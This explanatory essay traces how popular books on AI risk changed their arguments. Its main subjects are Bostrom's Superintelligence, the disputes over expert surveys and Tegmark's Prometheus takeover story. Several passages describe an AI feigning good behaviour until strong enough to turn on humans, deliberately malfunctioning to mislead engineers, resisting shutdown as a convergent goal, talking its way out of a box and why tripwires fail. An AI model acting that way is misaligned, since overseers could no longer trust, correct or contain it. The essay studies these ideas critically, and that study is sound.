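# How popular books on AI risk have changed their arguments since 2014

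## The books, the two sides and how to tell that an argument has changed

Popular books on AI risk are books for general readers about whether advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or take control of the future from humans. The worry reached a wide public with *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford. Since then, some authors have warned of catastrophe and others have replied that the fear is mistaken, premature or a distraction. AI changed enormously over the same years, so the arguments may have changed too. When Bostrom's book came out, no program could beat a top professional at the board game Go without a handicap. By October 2026, CBS News was describing a "barrage of reports" about AI agents defying the people who made them (*Kevin Roose on AI*, 2026).

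An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Mass unemployment would not normally qualify, but some writers use the term more loosely. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), for example, counts "extreme labor market disruption" among AI's existential risks. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Some authors reserve the word for a machine smarter than all of humanity together.

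Alignment is the job of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. This is hard because of how engineers make a large language model, the kind of neural network that learns from huge amounts of text and underlies systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. As Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure, then adjust them by running a fairly simple optimisation algorithm over trillions of words for months. The final numbers determine how the model behaves, but nobody can read them line by line, as a programmer reads ordinary code, to look up what the system is aiming at.

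### What kind of source a trade book is

Publishers call a book for readers outside the academy a trade book. NYU Press (2020), advising would-be authors, says that such books put narrative and readability ahead of footnotes, and that it matters whether the topic and the author can sell. So a trade editor works on pace, clarity and force. A research paper usually goes to referees in the author's own field, who can demand a missing test or a weaker claim before a journal accepts it. (Much AI research first appears as preprints, without that step, so the contrast is less clean than it sounds.)

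Commercial publishers have historically avoided fact-checking and left accuracy to authors, according to *How Book Publishers Can Combat Misinformation* (Publishers Weekly, 2024). The late Random House publisher Daniel Menaker explained in 2010 that checking every book would cost too much. A scientist who writes trade books says in *A critique of Yuval Harari's popular-science writing* (Why Evolution Is True, 2022) that contracts make the author responsible for errors, but that many publishers do send popular science manuscripts to outside experts. These experts are unpaid and have little reason to check details. Errors appear on both sides of the AI dispute. *Getting the facts right*, Marshall's 2024 *New Scientist* article on the problem, names both Yuval Noah Harari, who warns about AI, and Steven Pinker, who thinks the warnings are misguided.

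University presses are an exception. Most must put every book, including trade titles, through some kind of peer review, as University of Wisconsin Press explains in *Why does my book for general readers need to be peer reviewed?* (2025). For trade titles, the form of review varies and the reviewer may be another author in the genre. University presses published five of the books in the table below: those by Bostrom, Kate Crawford, Erik Larson and Shannon Vallor, and the one by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Four of the five reject or play down the extinction argument, which gives the sceptics a slight edge in vetting. That doesn't make them right, since a reviewer can catch a bad citation much more easily than a bad forecast.

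The last difference is that a book covers events only up to a fixed date. An author hands over the manuscript months before publication, and in AI a few months can matter a lot. Later developments have to go into a new edition, a website or another book.

### Alarmed and reassuring authors

An alarmed book is one whose main claim is that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanent loss of control. Kraus traces the line from Bostrom through Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and Darren McKee's *Uncontrollable* (2023) to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades. Alarmed authors differ in what they expect. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction follows almost automatically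 from building superintelligence with anything like current methods, whereas Tegmark describes a range of futures, some of them very good.

In a reassuring book, the author argues that this danger is unreal, remote or overstated. The label covers only extinction and loss of control, so a reassuring author may still be very worried about something else.

The present-harms critics hold that AI's real dangers are current ones, such as bias, surveillance, labour abuse and concentrated corporate power. Vallor, a philosopher of technology and the author of *The AI Mirror* (2024), says in Nautilus' *Essential Reading in an Era of AI Doomsaying* (2026) that AI is dangerous, "maybe not to all human life", but to people's agency, their relationships and their willingness to think for themselves. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow takes a harder line. Solove (2026) reports in *Cory Doctorow's The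 Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* that Doctorow regards AI as a tool under people's control, and thinks that talk of an uncontrollable monster hides the people who build and deploy it. Doctorow is alarmed instead by the circular financing behind the industry, according to Jain (2026) in *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI*.

The table gives the present-harms critics their own label because they fit neither side neatly. They agree with Pinker about extinction, but are often closer to Yudkowsky on whether anyone should trust the AI companies. Calling journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) "reassuring" will sound odd to anyone who has read it, since it describes the industry as a colonial project that runs on other people's labour, land and water.

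Some of them go further and say that the extinction story comes from the industry. The science writer Philip Ball makes this case in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for *Prospect*. He is partly right about who repeats the story now, because AI executives do talk about extinction. But the story didn't start with the industry, since Yudkowsky was publishing the argument on blogs between 2005 and 2008, years before OpenAI existed.

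Some recent books don't fit either side. In *Obsolete* (2026), Garrison Lovely treats "existing harm or existential threat" as a false binary and blames the same companies for both. Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* (2026) is a reporter's history of the race to superintelligence and doesn't argue for either side. Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" holds that even transformative AI will have its effects slowly. This position is important but has no book yet, only the essay and what Narayanan calls "an ongoing book project", so the table lists their earlier *AI Snake Oil*.

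| Date | Book | Side | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | James Barrat, *Our Final Invention* | Alarmed | The race to human-level AI will produce something its makers cannot control |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Alarmed | The first superintelligence could settle humanity's fate, and its goals may be wrong |
| *March 2016* | *AlphaGo beats Go champion Lee Sedol* | | |
| 2017 | Max Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | Alarmed | Futures with AI run from utopia to extinction, and people should steer now |
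| 2018 | Steven Pinker, *Enlightenment Now* | Reassuring | Intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate |
| 2019 | Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, *Rebooting AI* | Reassuring | Current AI is brittle, and people trust it too much |
| 2019 | Stuart Russell, *Human Compatible* | Alarmed | Machines with fixed objectives are dangerous; build them unsure of what people want |
| 2019 | Melanie Mitchell, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* | Reassuring | AI lacks understanding, and superintelligence is far off |
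| 2020 | Toby Ord, *The Precipice* | Alarmed | AI is the largest existential risk of the coming century |
| 2021 | Kate Crawford, *Atlas of AI* | Present-harms critic | AI is an industry that extracts minerals, labour and data |
| 2021 | Erik Larson, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* | Reassuring | Nobody knows how to program the kind of inference human thought needs |
| *Nov. 2022* | *OpenAI releases ChatGPT* | | |
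| 2023 | Mustafa Suleyman, *The Coming Wave* | Between | AI and synthetic biology will spread fast, and states must find ways to contain them |
| 2023 | Darren McKee, *Uncontrollable* | Alarmed | Superintelligence may come soon, and nobody knows how to control it |
| 2024 | Shannon Vallor, *The AI Mirror* | Present-harms critic | AI reflects humanity's past and weakens its confidence in its own judgement |
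| 2024 | Yuval Noah Harari, *Nexus* | Alarmed | AI could come to dominate by telling its own stories |
| 2024 | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *AI Snake Oil* | Reassuring | Much AI does not work as sold; worry about what people and companies do with it |
| *2025–26* | *Autonomous agents come into wide use* | | |
| 2025 | Adam Becker, *More Everything Forever* | Reassuring | Silicon Valley's AI gods and space empires are fantasies that serve the powerful |
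| 2025 | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, *The AI Con* | Present-harms critic | "AI" is hype that covers for exploitation |
| 2025 | Karen Hao, *Empire of AI* | Present-harms critic | AI companies behave like colonial empires |
| 2025 | James Barrat, *The Intelligence Explosion* | Alarmed | Chatbots have brought the danger of 2013 much closer |
| 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Alarmed | Superintelligence built with current methods kills everyone |
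| 2026 | Robert Wright, *The God Test* | Alarmed | The dangers are grave, but shared fear could make people cooperate |
| 2026 | Cory Doctorow, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* | Present-harms critic | AI is overhyped, and bosses use it to turn workers into its assistants |
| 2026 | Garrison Lovely, *Obsolete* | Between | A few companies are racing to replace people, and the public can stop them |
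| 2026 | Kevin Roose, *The AGI Chronicles* | Neither | How a small group of executives started the race to superintelligence |

The italic rows mark points at which the evidence changed. AlphaGo, a program from the Google laboratory DeepMind, reached the top level at Go by learning from games and self-play instead of following rules written by experts. ChatGPT gave the public a capable language model, and a million people were using it within days. The agents of 2025 and 2026 carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, so people can observe machines acting against instructions. The table places books by publication date, which is only a rough guide to what their authors knew. Authors who published in the spring of 2025 had finished writing before most of these agents existed.

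### Four things that can happen to a claim

A reader can tell whether an argument has changed by taking one claim from an author's earlier work and looking for it in the later work. There are four possible outcomes.

An author may have withdrawn an argument, which means saying in public that it was wrong. The clearest case in these books concerns water. Hao wrote in *Empire of AI* that a Google data centre proposed for Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could need more than a thousand times the water consumed by the whole population. A reader, Andy Masley, questioned the number. Hao (2025) found that a government document had printed litres instead of cubic metres, which are a thousand litres each. The printed figure implied that each of the town's roughly 88,000 residents used about 160 millilitres a day, less than a glass. With the right units, the data centre's permitted maximum of 169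 litres a second comes to 5.33 billion litres a year, which is 1.045 times the residents' 5.10 billion. Hao sent the publisher a corrected sentence, but copies already sold still have the old one.

A claim is silently dropped if it was in the earlier work and is missing from the later one without explanation. The closest example is fast takeoff, the idea that AI will pass from roughly human level to superintelligence in days or months. It was central to Yudkowsky's writing in the 2000s. In *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier found that the book gives the idea two sentences in the introduction, and thought the book's argument failed without it. A reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title), argues that Yudkowsky and Soares left the idea out on purpose, to show that they didn't need it. In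 a comment on the reply, Collier conceded having put the point too strongly, but still held that the book needs some sharp jump between the first dangerous AI and everything before it. Yudkowsky still believed that a fast takeoff was at least fairly likely, so "silently dropped" describes what is in a text, not necessarily what its author believes.

A re-argued claim keeps its conclusion but gets new support. Collier points out that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AI by hand, and thought its values would warp beyond recognition as it rapidly rewrote itself. The 2025 book also predicts alien values, but for a different reason, which is that engineers grow modern AI through training instead of crafting it, so they cannot put the values in directly. Collier finds it suspicious that the conclusion stayed the same when the premise was reversed. A defender can say that a conclusion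 which survives a complete change of technology is probably robust. Either reading could be right, and a reader can choose between them by asking whether the new support would persuade someone who had never heard the old argument.

Finally, an author may have kept a claim without adding new support for it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objections that a superintelligence might find humans useful or might trade with them. According to Collier, people were making both the objections and the replies in 2008. Keeping a claim is not a fault if nothing has happened to test it.

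The Yudkowsky examples compare blog posts with a book, which is not ideal because a trade author has less space than a blogger and can't assume that readers already follow the subject.

### What the comparison cannot show

The table is weighted towards books that people argued about, and a different compiler would have chosen differently. Because it is not a random sample, counting its rows cannot show whether authors in general have grown more or less alarmed.

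The list also includes only English-language books, mostly by authors who live in the United States or Britain. It therefore omits Olle Häggström's *Tänkande maskiner* (2021), a Swedish-language introduction to AI risk. Vallor recommends *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection of essays edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal on how people in Latin America, Africa and East and Southeast Asia picture intelligent machines. The books in the table discuss hardly any of those views.

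Most of these authors wrote only one of the books. If the books on the alarmed side in 2025 differ from those of 2014, it is usually because different people wrote them, so the difference doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Direct evidence of a change of mind can come only from authors, such as Barrat, who published both before and after capable systems arrived.

Omissions are weak evidence even then. An editor may have cut a chapter because it was slow, or the author may have moved the material elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares put many of their answers to objections on a website that goes with the book, so a reader who had only the printed copy would think they had ignored points they discuss at length. A confident claim, on the other hand, may overstate the author's view, because a publisher wants a title that sells. Collier remarks that the book is not called "If Anyone Builds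 It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die", a claim Collier would accept. Yudkowsky and Soares plainly mean the stronger version, since Yudkowsky has said much the same for years without a publisher. When an author has no such record, a reader often can't tell how much of the certainty came from the publisher's marketing.

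## 2014: the argument of Bostrom's "Superintelligence"

Bostrom's thesis is alarming, but he hedges it a good deal. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) notes that Bostrom says in the preface that he expects to have made many mistakes, and that he allows for human-level machine intelligence arriving by mid-century, considerably sooner, or much later. According to BioEdge, *Superintelligence* became a New York Times bestseller, with endorsements from Bill Gates and Elon Musk.

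Much of Bostrom's case was already in print. James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, had warned in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that a self-improving AI would gather resources and resist shutdown whatever its makers intended, and that companies and governments were racing to build one with no plan for controlling it. Barrat drew on interviews with people in the field, including the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 papers Bostrom also credits. Brundage counts Barrat's book among the "journalistic books" on the subject and finds Bostrom's clearer and more rigorous.

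In outline, Bostrom argued that a machine reaches human-level intelligence, improves until nobody can stop it, and then pursues goals that leave no room for people. Critics could challenge this argument step by step, but they first had to write out the steps. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that he often leaves his conclusion implicit, and it restates the book as explicit premises. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, also restates the argument, using numbered propositions.

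### From human level to far beyond it

Bostrom starts with the possible routes to superintelligence. Programmers could build it as software (AI), or engineers could scan a human brain in fine detail and run the result on a computer (whole brain emulation). Drugs, diet or genetic selection could make people cleverer, and implants could link their brains to machines. People of ordinary intelligence could also form better networks and organisations.

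Routes to superintelligence that rely on improving people look slow. Gains from diet and public health shrink quickly, and genetic enhancement has to wait for children to grow up, according to Grace's (2014) chapter summary in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book. Software doesn't have to grow up, and its makers can copy it, edit it and give it more memory. It may also run much faster than a brain. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critical review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quotes Bostrom's estimate that physics allows at least a millionfold speedup over the brain. At that speed, a machine would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Bostrom therefore considers AI the most plausible route.

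Bostrom calls the takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. (For comparing the books a cruder split is enough: fast for days or months, slow for years or decades.) To think about which is likely, he uses a simple formula:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is the system's intelligence and *t* is time. *O*, the optimisation power, is the effort that goes into improving the system. *R*, the recalcitrance, is how hard the system is to improve.

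Suppose a system starts at 100 units of intelligence, and each further unit takes 10 units of effort. If an outside team supplies 100 units of effort a month, the system gains 10 units a month and reaches 700 after five years. Now suppose the system does the work itself, and its monthly effort equals its intelligence. It still gains 10 units in the first month, but it starts the second month at 110, so it gains 11, then 12.1 in the third. After five years it has passed 30,000. Each unit still takes 10 units of effort, but each improvement now adds to the effort available for the next one.

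Bostrom calls the point where a system's own work drives most of its further improvement the "crossover". In one of his worked examples, the system's intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months. He immediately adds that no real system could do this, because it would run into the physical limits of computing, and he offers the equations "for illustration only".

The formula by itself predicts nothing, so the argument depends on what happens to recalcitrance. Bostrom thinks it could be low for AI. An otherwise complete system might be missing only a single insight. A successful project could buy far more hardware, and a machine that read as well as a person could read everything on the internet. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, but he doesn't rule out a slow one.

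Grace found this weak. She asked why the builders would not have used cheap hardware and large amounts of text already, on the way to human level, if these were such easy gains. Language models did later learn from much of the internet while they were still far below human level at most work. She also doubted that the crossover was near. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only very slightly sooner. For the loop to matter, a system has to do most of the work of its own development.

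Benthall disputes Bostrom's view of recalcitrance. If, in the example above, the effort needed for each improvement rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, the self-improving system gains 10 units every month forever, like the one with the outside team, and there is no explosion. This could easily happen if researchers find the easy improvements first. Benthall is wrong to say that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, since Bostrom expects it on the biological routes and near the physical limits. But the dispute is about the range between human level and those limits, where Bostrom offers little besides plausible stories.

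Benthall also tries to show that recalcitrance must rise, by looking at prediction, a skill that any self-improving system needs. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, until its calculations are perfect, or faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It cannot improve its starting assumptions intelligently without new data, which it has to get from the outside world. This is a good argument against a program that becomes brilliant by pure thought on one computer, but a much weaker one against a system that rents more computers and looks for data. Benthall grants that the argument isn't decisive.

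### Why the leader might take everything

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether anyone gets one depends mainly on how long takeoff lasts compared with the time between the leading project and the next. Grace (2014) reports in *Superintelligence 7* that this gap was a few months to a few years in the historical cases Bostrom considers. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader will probably finish before the runner-up has begun. If it lasts twenty years, rivals have time to copy the work, buy it or steal it.

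The winner could then form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve the world's major coordination problems. A singleton might be a machine, a government or something else, and it need not be cruel. *Superintelligence 8* lists six skills that would help an AI form one: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Bostrom calls a skill a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together.

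The economist Robin Hanson thought no single project could outrun the rest of the world. He saw intelligence as a name for having many good mental tools, so there is "no one place to improve it", and one team could not outpace everyone else's work on all the tools at once. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote a guest section for Grace's post, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world. One commenter objected that the team need only beat the world's armies, or could steal what it did not produce. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave it smaller than the world's militaries, and that the world would probably be better prepared by then. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could lead to a decisive advantage, especially if it took most people by surprise,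 but they disagreed about how likely such a change was.

### Goals, and behaviour that hides them

None of this is bad news if the machine has good goals, but Bostrom argues that intelligence doesn't guarantee them. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It is his answer to the many people who expect such an intelligent machine to be wise as well. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), which shares its title with the book's seventh chapter, defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have any amount of that skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom says that even if there are moral truths, and anybody who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them, a machine might plan superbly and lack the faculty for grasping them.

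The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it does not show that a sand-counting machine is likely. Readers on both sides have missed this. To argue that such a machine is likely, Bostrom relies on a separate claim that simple goals are easier to build into a machine than human values are. This assumes that somebody writes the goal down, an assumption that later authors who were alarmed about AI had to replace. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) finds no definition of a final goal in Bostrom's argument, even though his replies to critics depend on final goals being stable and overriding everything else. People's goals often aren't like that, and he gives no proof that a machine's would be.

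The next step is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals favour the same means. Bostrom lists five of these means:

- staying in existence, since an agent that has gone can't pursue its goal
- keeping its present goals, since a future self with other goals would not finish the job
- becoming more intelligent
- getting better technology
- acquiring resources

Even an AI with a modest goal could use resources without limit. An AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could, once it has made them, use more resources to count them again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking doesn't require the AI to give up anything it values, it never has a reason to stop. Bostrom limits the conclusion about unlimited resources to an agent without serious rivals, and admits that the case with rivals is complicated and poorly understood. Popular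 retellings tend to omit this qualification. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, later tested both theses against four kinds of objection, including moral realism and the messiness of human motives, and found reason for caution but no refutation.

The argument continues in the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?", which Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) considers the most important in the book. The chapter describes the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and acts against humans once it is strong enough to succeed. Bostrom illustrates this with a story, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In the story, smarter self-driving cars have crashed less for years and smarter drones have killed fewer bystanders, so everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test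 a new general system in a sealed environment, where it cooperates well, and they let it out. Their conclusion was true of weak systems but doesn't apply to this one, because a system clever enough to understand its position has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. It might even malfunction on purpose to mislead the engineers into trusting its successor.

Bostrom's argument is uncomfortable for anyone who believes in testing, because it implies that good behaviour isn't evidence of good goals. An AI planning a treacherous turn would look the same as a harmless one. This also makes the argument a little too convenient for Bostrom, since good behaviour can't count against it. The claim could still be tested in other ways. Researchers might learn to read a system's goals from its inner workings, or they might catch a system that tried deception before it was good at it.

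A treacherous turn can also happen without early planning by the AI. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by giving good answers, being charming and earning money. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would do the job better. Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation", in which the machine satisfies the words of a goal in a way that defeats their purpose. The best-known example of a goal going wrong is the paperclip maximiser, an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth, people included, into paperclips. Bostrom puts it under a related heading, "infrastructure profusion", because the harm comes from how much the machine builds. Brundage quotes another example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep people safe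 and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

Davis, who went on to write *Rebooting AI* with Gary Marcus, thought such stories made the machine implausibly stupid. An AI that could manipulate people would need to understand what they consider moral, and Davis asked what the technical difficulty would be in getting an AI that understands morality to follow it. MIRI replies that understanding a motive is different from having it, since a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. That seems right, and it changes what the paperclip story is about. The makers have failed to make the machine care about what they meant, even though it may understand them perfectly well.

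Some steps depend more than others on a discontinuity, a sudden jump in AI ability that people could not have prepared for by working with earlier systems.

| Step | Does it need a discontinuity? |
|---|---|
| Machines can far exceed human intelligence | No. It could take centuries |
| Improvement runs away after the crossover | If takeoff is fast, this is the discontinuity |
| One project gains a decisive strategic advantage | Nearly always. Otherwise rivals must fail to catch up for years |
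| Orthogonality thesis | No. It is about which minds are possible |
| Instrumental convergence | No, though rivals would limit what an agent could safely grab |
| Treacherous turn | In part. The behaviour changes suddenly, and weaker systems must not have given a clear warning |
| Perverse instantiation | Not for the mistake, only for the claim that nobody gets to correct it |

Someone who expects gradual progress can accept most of Bostrom's claims about machines' goals and still reject his scenario in which a single machine takes over. Several authors alarmed about AI moved toward this position between 2017 and 2020.

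### The proposed controls

Bostrom sorts the ways of keeping a superintelligence safe into two groups. The first, capability control, limits what the machine can do. Its makers might confine it to an isolated computer, which he calls boxing. They might also arrange rewards for cooperation, deliberately limit its speed or knowledge (stunting), or install tripwires that shut it down at the first sign of trouble.

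All of these methods look unreliable against a much more intelligent machine. Somebody has to communicate with a boxed machine to get any use out of it, and a superhuman manipulator might persuade that person to release it. A machine stunted enough to be safe may be too limited to be worth building. Tripwires that monitor behaviour are of little help against a treacherous turn, because the machine's behaviour looks fine beforehand.

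The second group, motivation selection, consists of ways to give the machine safe goals. The makers could write rules for it directly, at the risk of perverse instantiation. They could give it small ambitions, but the example of the 32 paperclips shows how hard a small ambition is to specify. They could start with something that already has decent motives, such as an emulated human, and enhance it. Or they could have the machine work out its goal from what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, which Bostrom calls indirect normativity. The difficulty with this last approach is in describing how to find human values rather than in listing them.

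Bostrom also distinguishes machines by the job they do. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign acts in the world on an open-ended mandate. Even an oracle, which sounds much the safest, can influence the world because people will act on its answers, and whoever owns it may gain enormous power over everyone else. Brundage thought this was the strongest part of the book because Bostrom shows that most of the intuitively appealing safeguards are surprisingly dangerous. He also noted that none of the better safeguards was anywhere near ready to build.

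The book is thinner on policy, and early readers disagreed about what Bostrom was recommending. Goertzel (2015), who had his own project to build general AI, thought Bostrom wanted heavy regulation, and perhaps a small set of government-approved researchers. Brundage found general principles, such as slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, but few concrete proposals and little on which technologies to slow or speed up, or how.

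### What served as evidence

In 2014 nobody had a system on which to test these claims, and Bostrom relied heavily on thought experiments, which can show that something is possible. The story of the sponsor shows that the wording of a goal can fail to express what was intended, but not how often competent engineers would make that mistake or fail to notice it in time.

Analogies were meant to fill some of the gap. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reports that he sometimes compares people, who dominate the planet, with gorillas, which are close to extinction. The comparison supports the claim that a difference in intelligence can become a huge difference in power, but it doesn't support a fast takeoff, since humans took a very long time to get so far ahead. Members of Grace's reading group proposed the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few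 hundred men with better technology defeated empires of millions. Others replied that the Spanish owed much of their victory to disease, and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Years later another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, responded to the point about rebels by arguing that an AI could recruit human allies too.

Davis argued the other side by analogy, pointing out that elephants have far bigger brains than mice but are not superintelligent by comparison. Yoshua Bengio, a neural network pioneer who later became prominent for warning about AI risk, made a similar point in 2015. He suspected that AI research might one day hit a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence might face the same wall. But he also said that anyone's view on this was an informed guess, a caveat that applies equally to the elephant and gorilla analogies.

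The book contains little about the AI of its day. Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College in London, objected that Bostrom declared AI dangerous without any detailed diagnosis of its methods, goals and successes. Wilks noted that Joseph Weizenbaum had also warned the public about a computer program, the early chatbot ELIZA, "but at least he built it first". One defence is that an argument about any sufficiently intelligent agent should not depend on how engineers build it. But an engineer cannot use such an argument to tell a dangerous design from a safe one.

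The closest thing to data was a survey, reported in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people in four groups to say when machines would be able to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. They then asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist, and to estimate how likely it was that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years, or within thirty. Under the same assumption, they asked how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be.

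| Group | Replies | 50% chance of human-level AI by | Superintelligence within 2 years / 30 years | Bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% / 60% | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% / 90% | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% / 55% | 19% |
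| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% / 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% / 75% | 31% |

The dates and takeoff figures are medians, and the last column adds two averages. The headline figure of 31% depends heavily on who replied. About two-thirds of the answers came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and those people were the most worried. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that compared the early surveys, judged that only the most-cited group avoided the main selection problems. Respondents in that group gave 2024, 2050 and 2070 as their three dates and put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8% on average, compared with 18% for the whole sample. But 71 of the 100 people in the group did not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of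 time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the non-respondents to answer, to see whether this group was more sceptical, but got only three more replies, which were too few to tell.

Still, 8% is a lot for the end of humanity, and these were senior technical researchers with no obvious stake in Bostrom's book. But the typical respondent gave only a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years, and the typical most-cited author gave 5%. So Bostrom's own poll supported his view that the stakes were high, but weakened the case for a fast takeoff, which a takeover by one machine most depends on.

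### The quarrel over the polls

Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* observed that by 2015, people who dismissed AI risk had gone from saying that only cranks worried about it to saying that no real expert did. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to prove the newer claim with a poll of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main American AI society asked 193 of its fellows in March 2016 when "we will achieve Superintelligence" as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni described anything over 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

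Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who in 2019 would publish his own book warning about AI, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat, while Bostrom had, and that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied to Bostrom saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. There were 29 replies, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll and was annoyed to be counted among the unworried. A danger that is decades away may still need decades of work. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had made the same point two years earlier, and its two writers expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did.

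The two polls hardly conflict. If human-level AI has an even chance of arriving by 2050, and superintelligence probably takes more than two years after that, then most people asked in 2016 should choose "more than 25 years". Bostrom thought his own respondents had put too little weight on late dates, and he had written that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was near. Dafoe and Russell were right about what Etzioni's poll could establish. In his short response, Etzioni did not defend his inference that distant dates meant a lack of danger. He apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and left time to settle the remaining differences.

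## 2017 to 2020: alarmed books turn to machine learning

The chapter of *Superintelligence* on giving machines goals has only about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, according to Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, 2020). In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. After DeepMind used this method to train AlphaGo, in part, an author alarmed about AI could hardly leave it out. Four books published between 2017 and 2020 added machine learning to the argument that AI is dangerous, though they differ in how much of Bostrom's argument they kept.

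### Tegmark's takeover story

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about the Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company. Nautilus reprinted the story as *The Last Invention of Man*. The team has built an AI called Prometheus that is very good at one task, programming other AI systems. They start it at nine on a Friday morning, on computers that hold a copy of much of the web but have no internet connection. Prometheus finishes its first redesign of itself by ten. That night it starts doing paid online chores, which earn more than two dollars for every dollar the team spends on rented computers. The Omegas then found a media company, and within three months it takes in over $100 million a day from animated series that Prometheus makes. They expand into inventions, news channels and election campaigns until they effectively govern the world.

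The details make a takeover easier to picture than Bostrom's outline does. The Omegas decide against selling computer games, an obvious way to get rich, because a game has to run on the customer's own machine and Prometheus might escape through it. But people stay in charge throughout, so the story is also about what a company could do with an obedient superintelligence. Tegmark doesn't expect the obedience to last, as Impett notes in *Prometheus Wired*.

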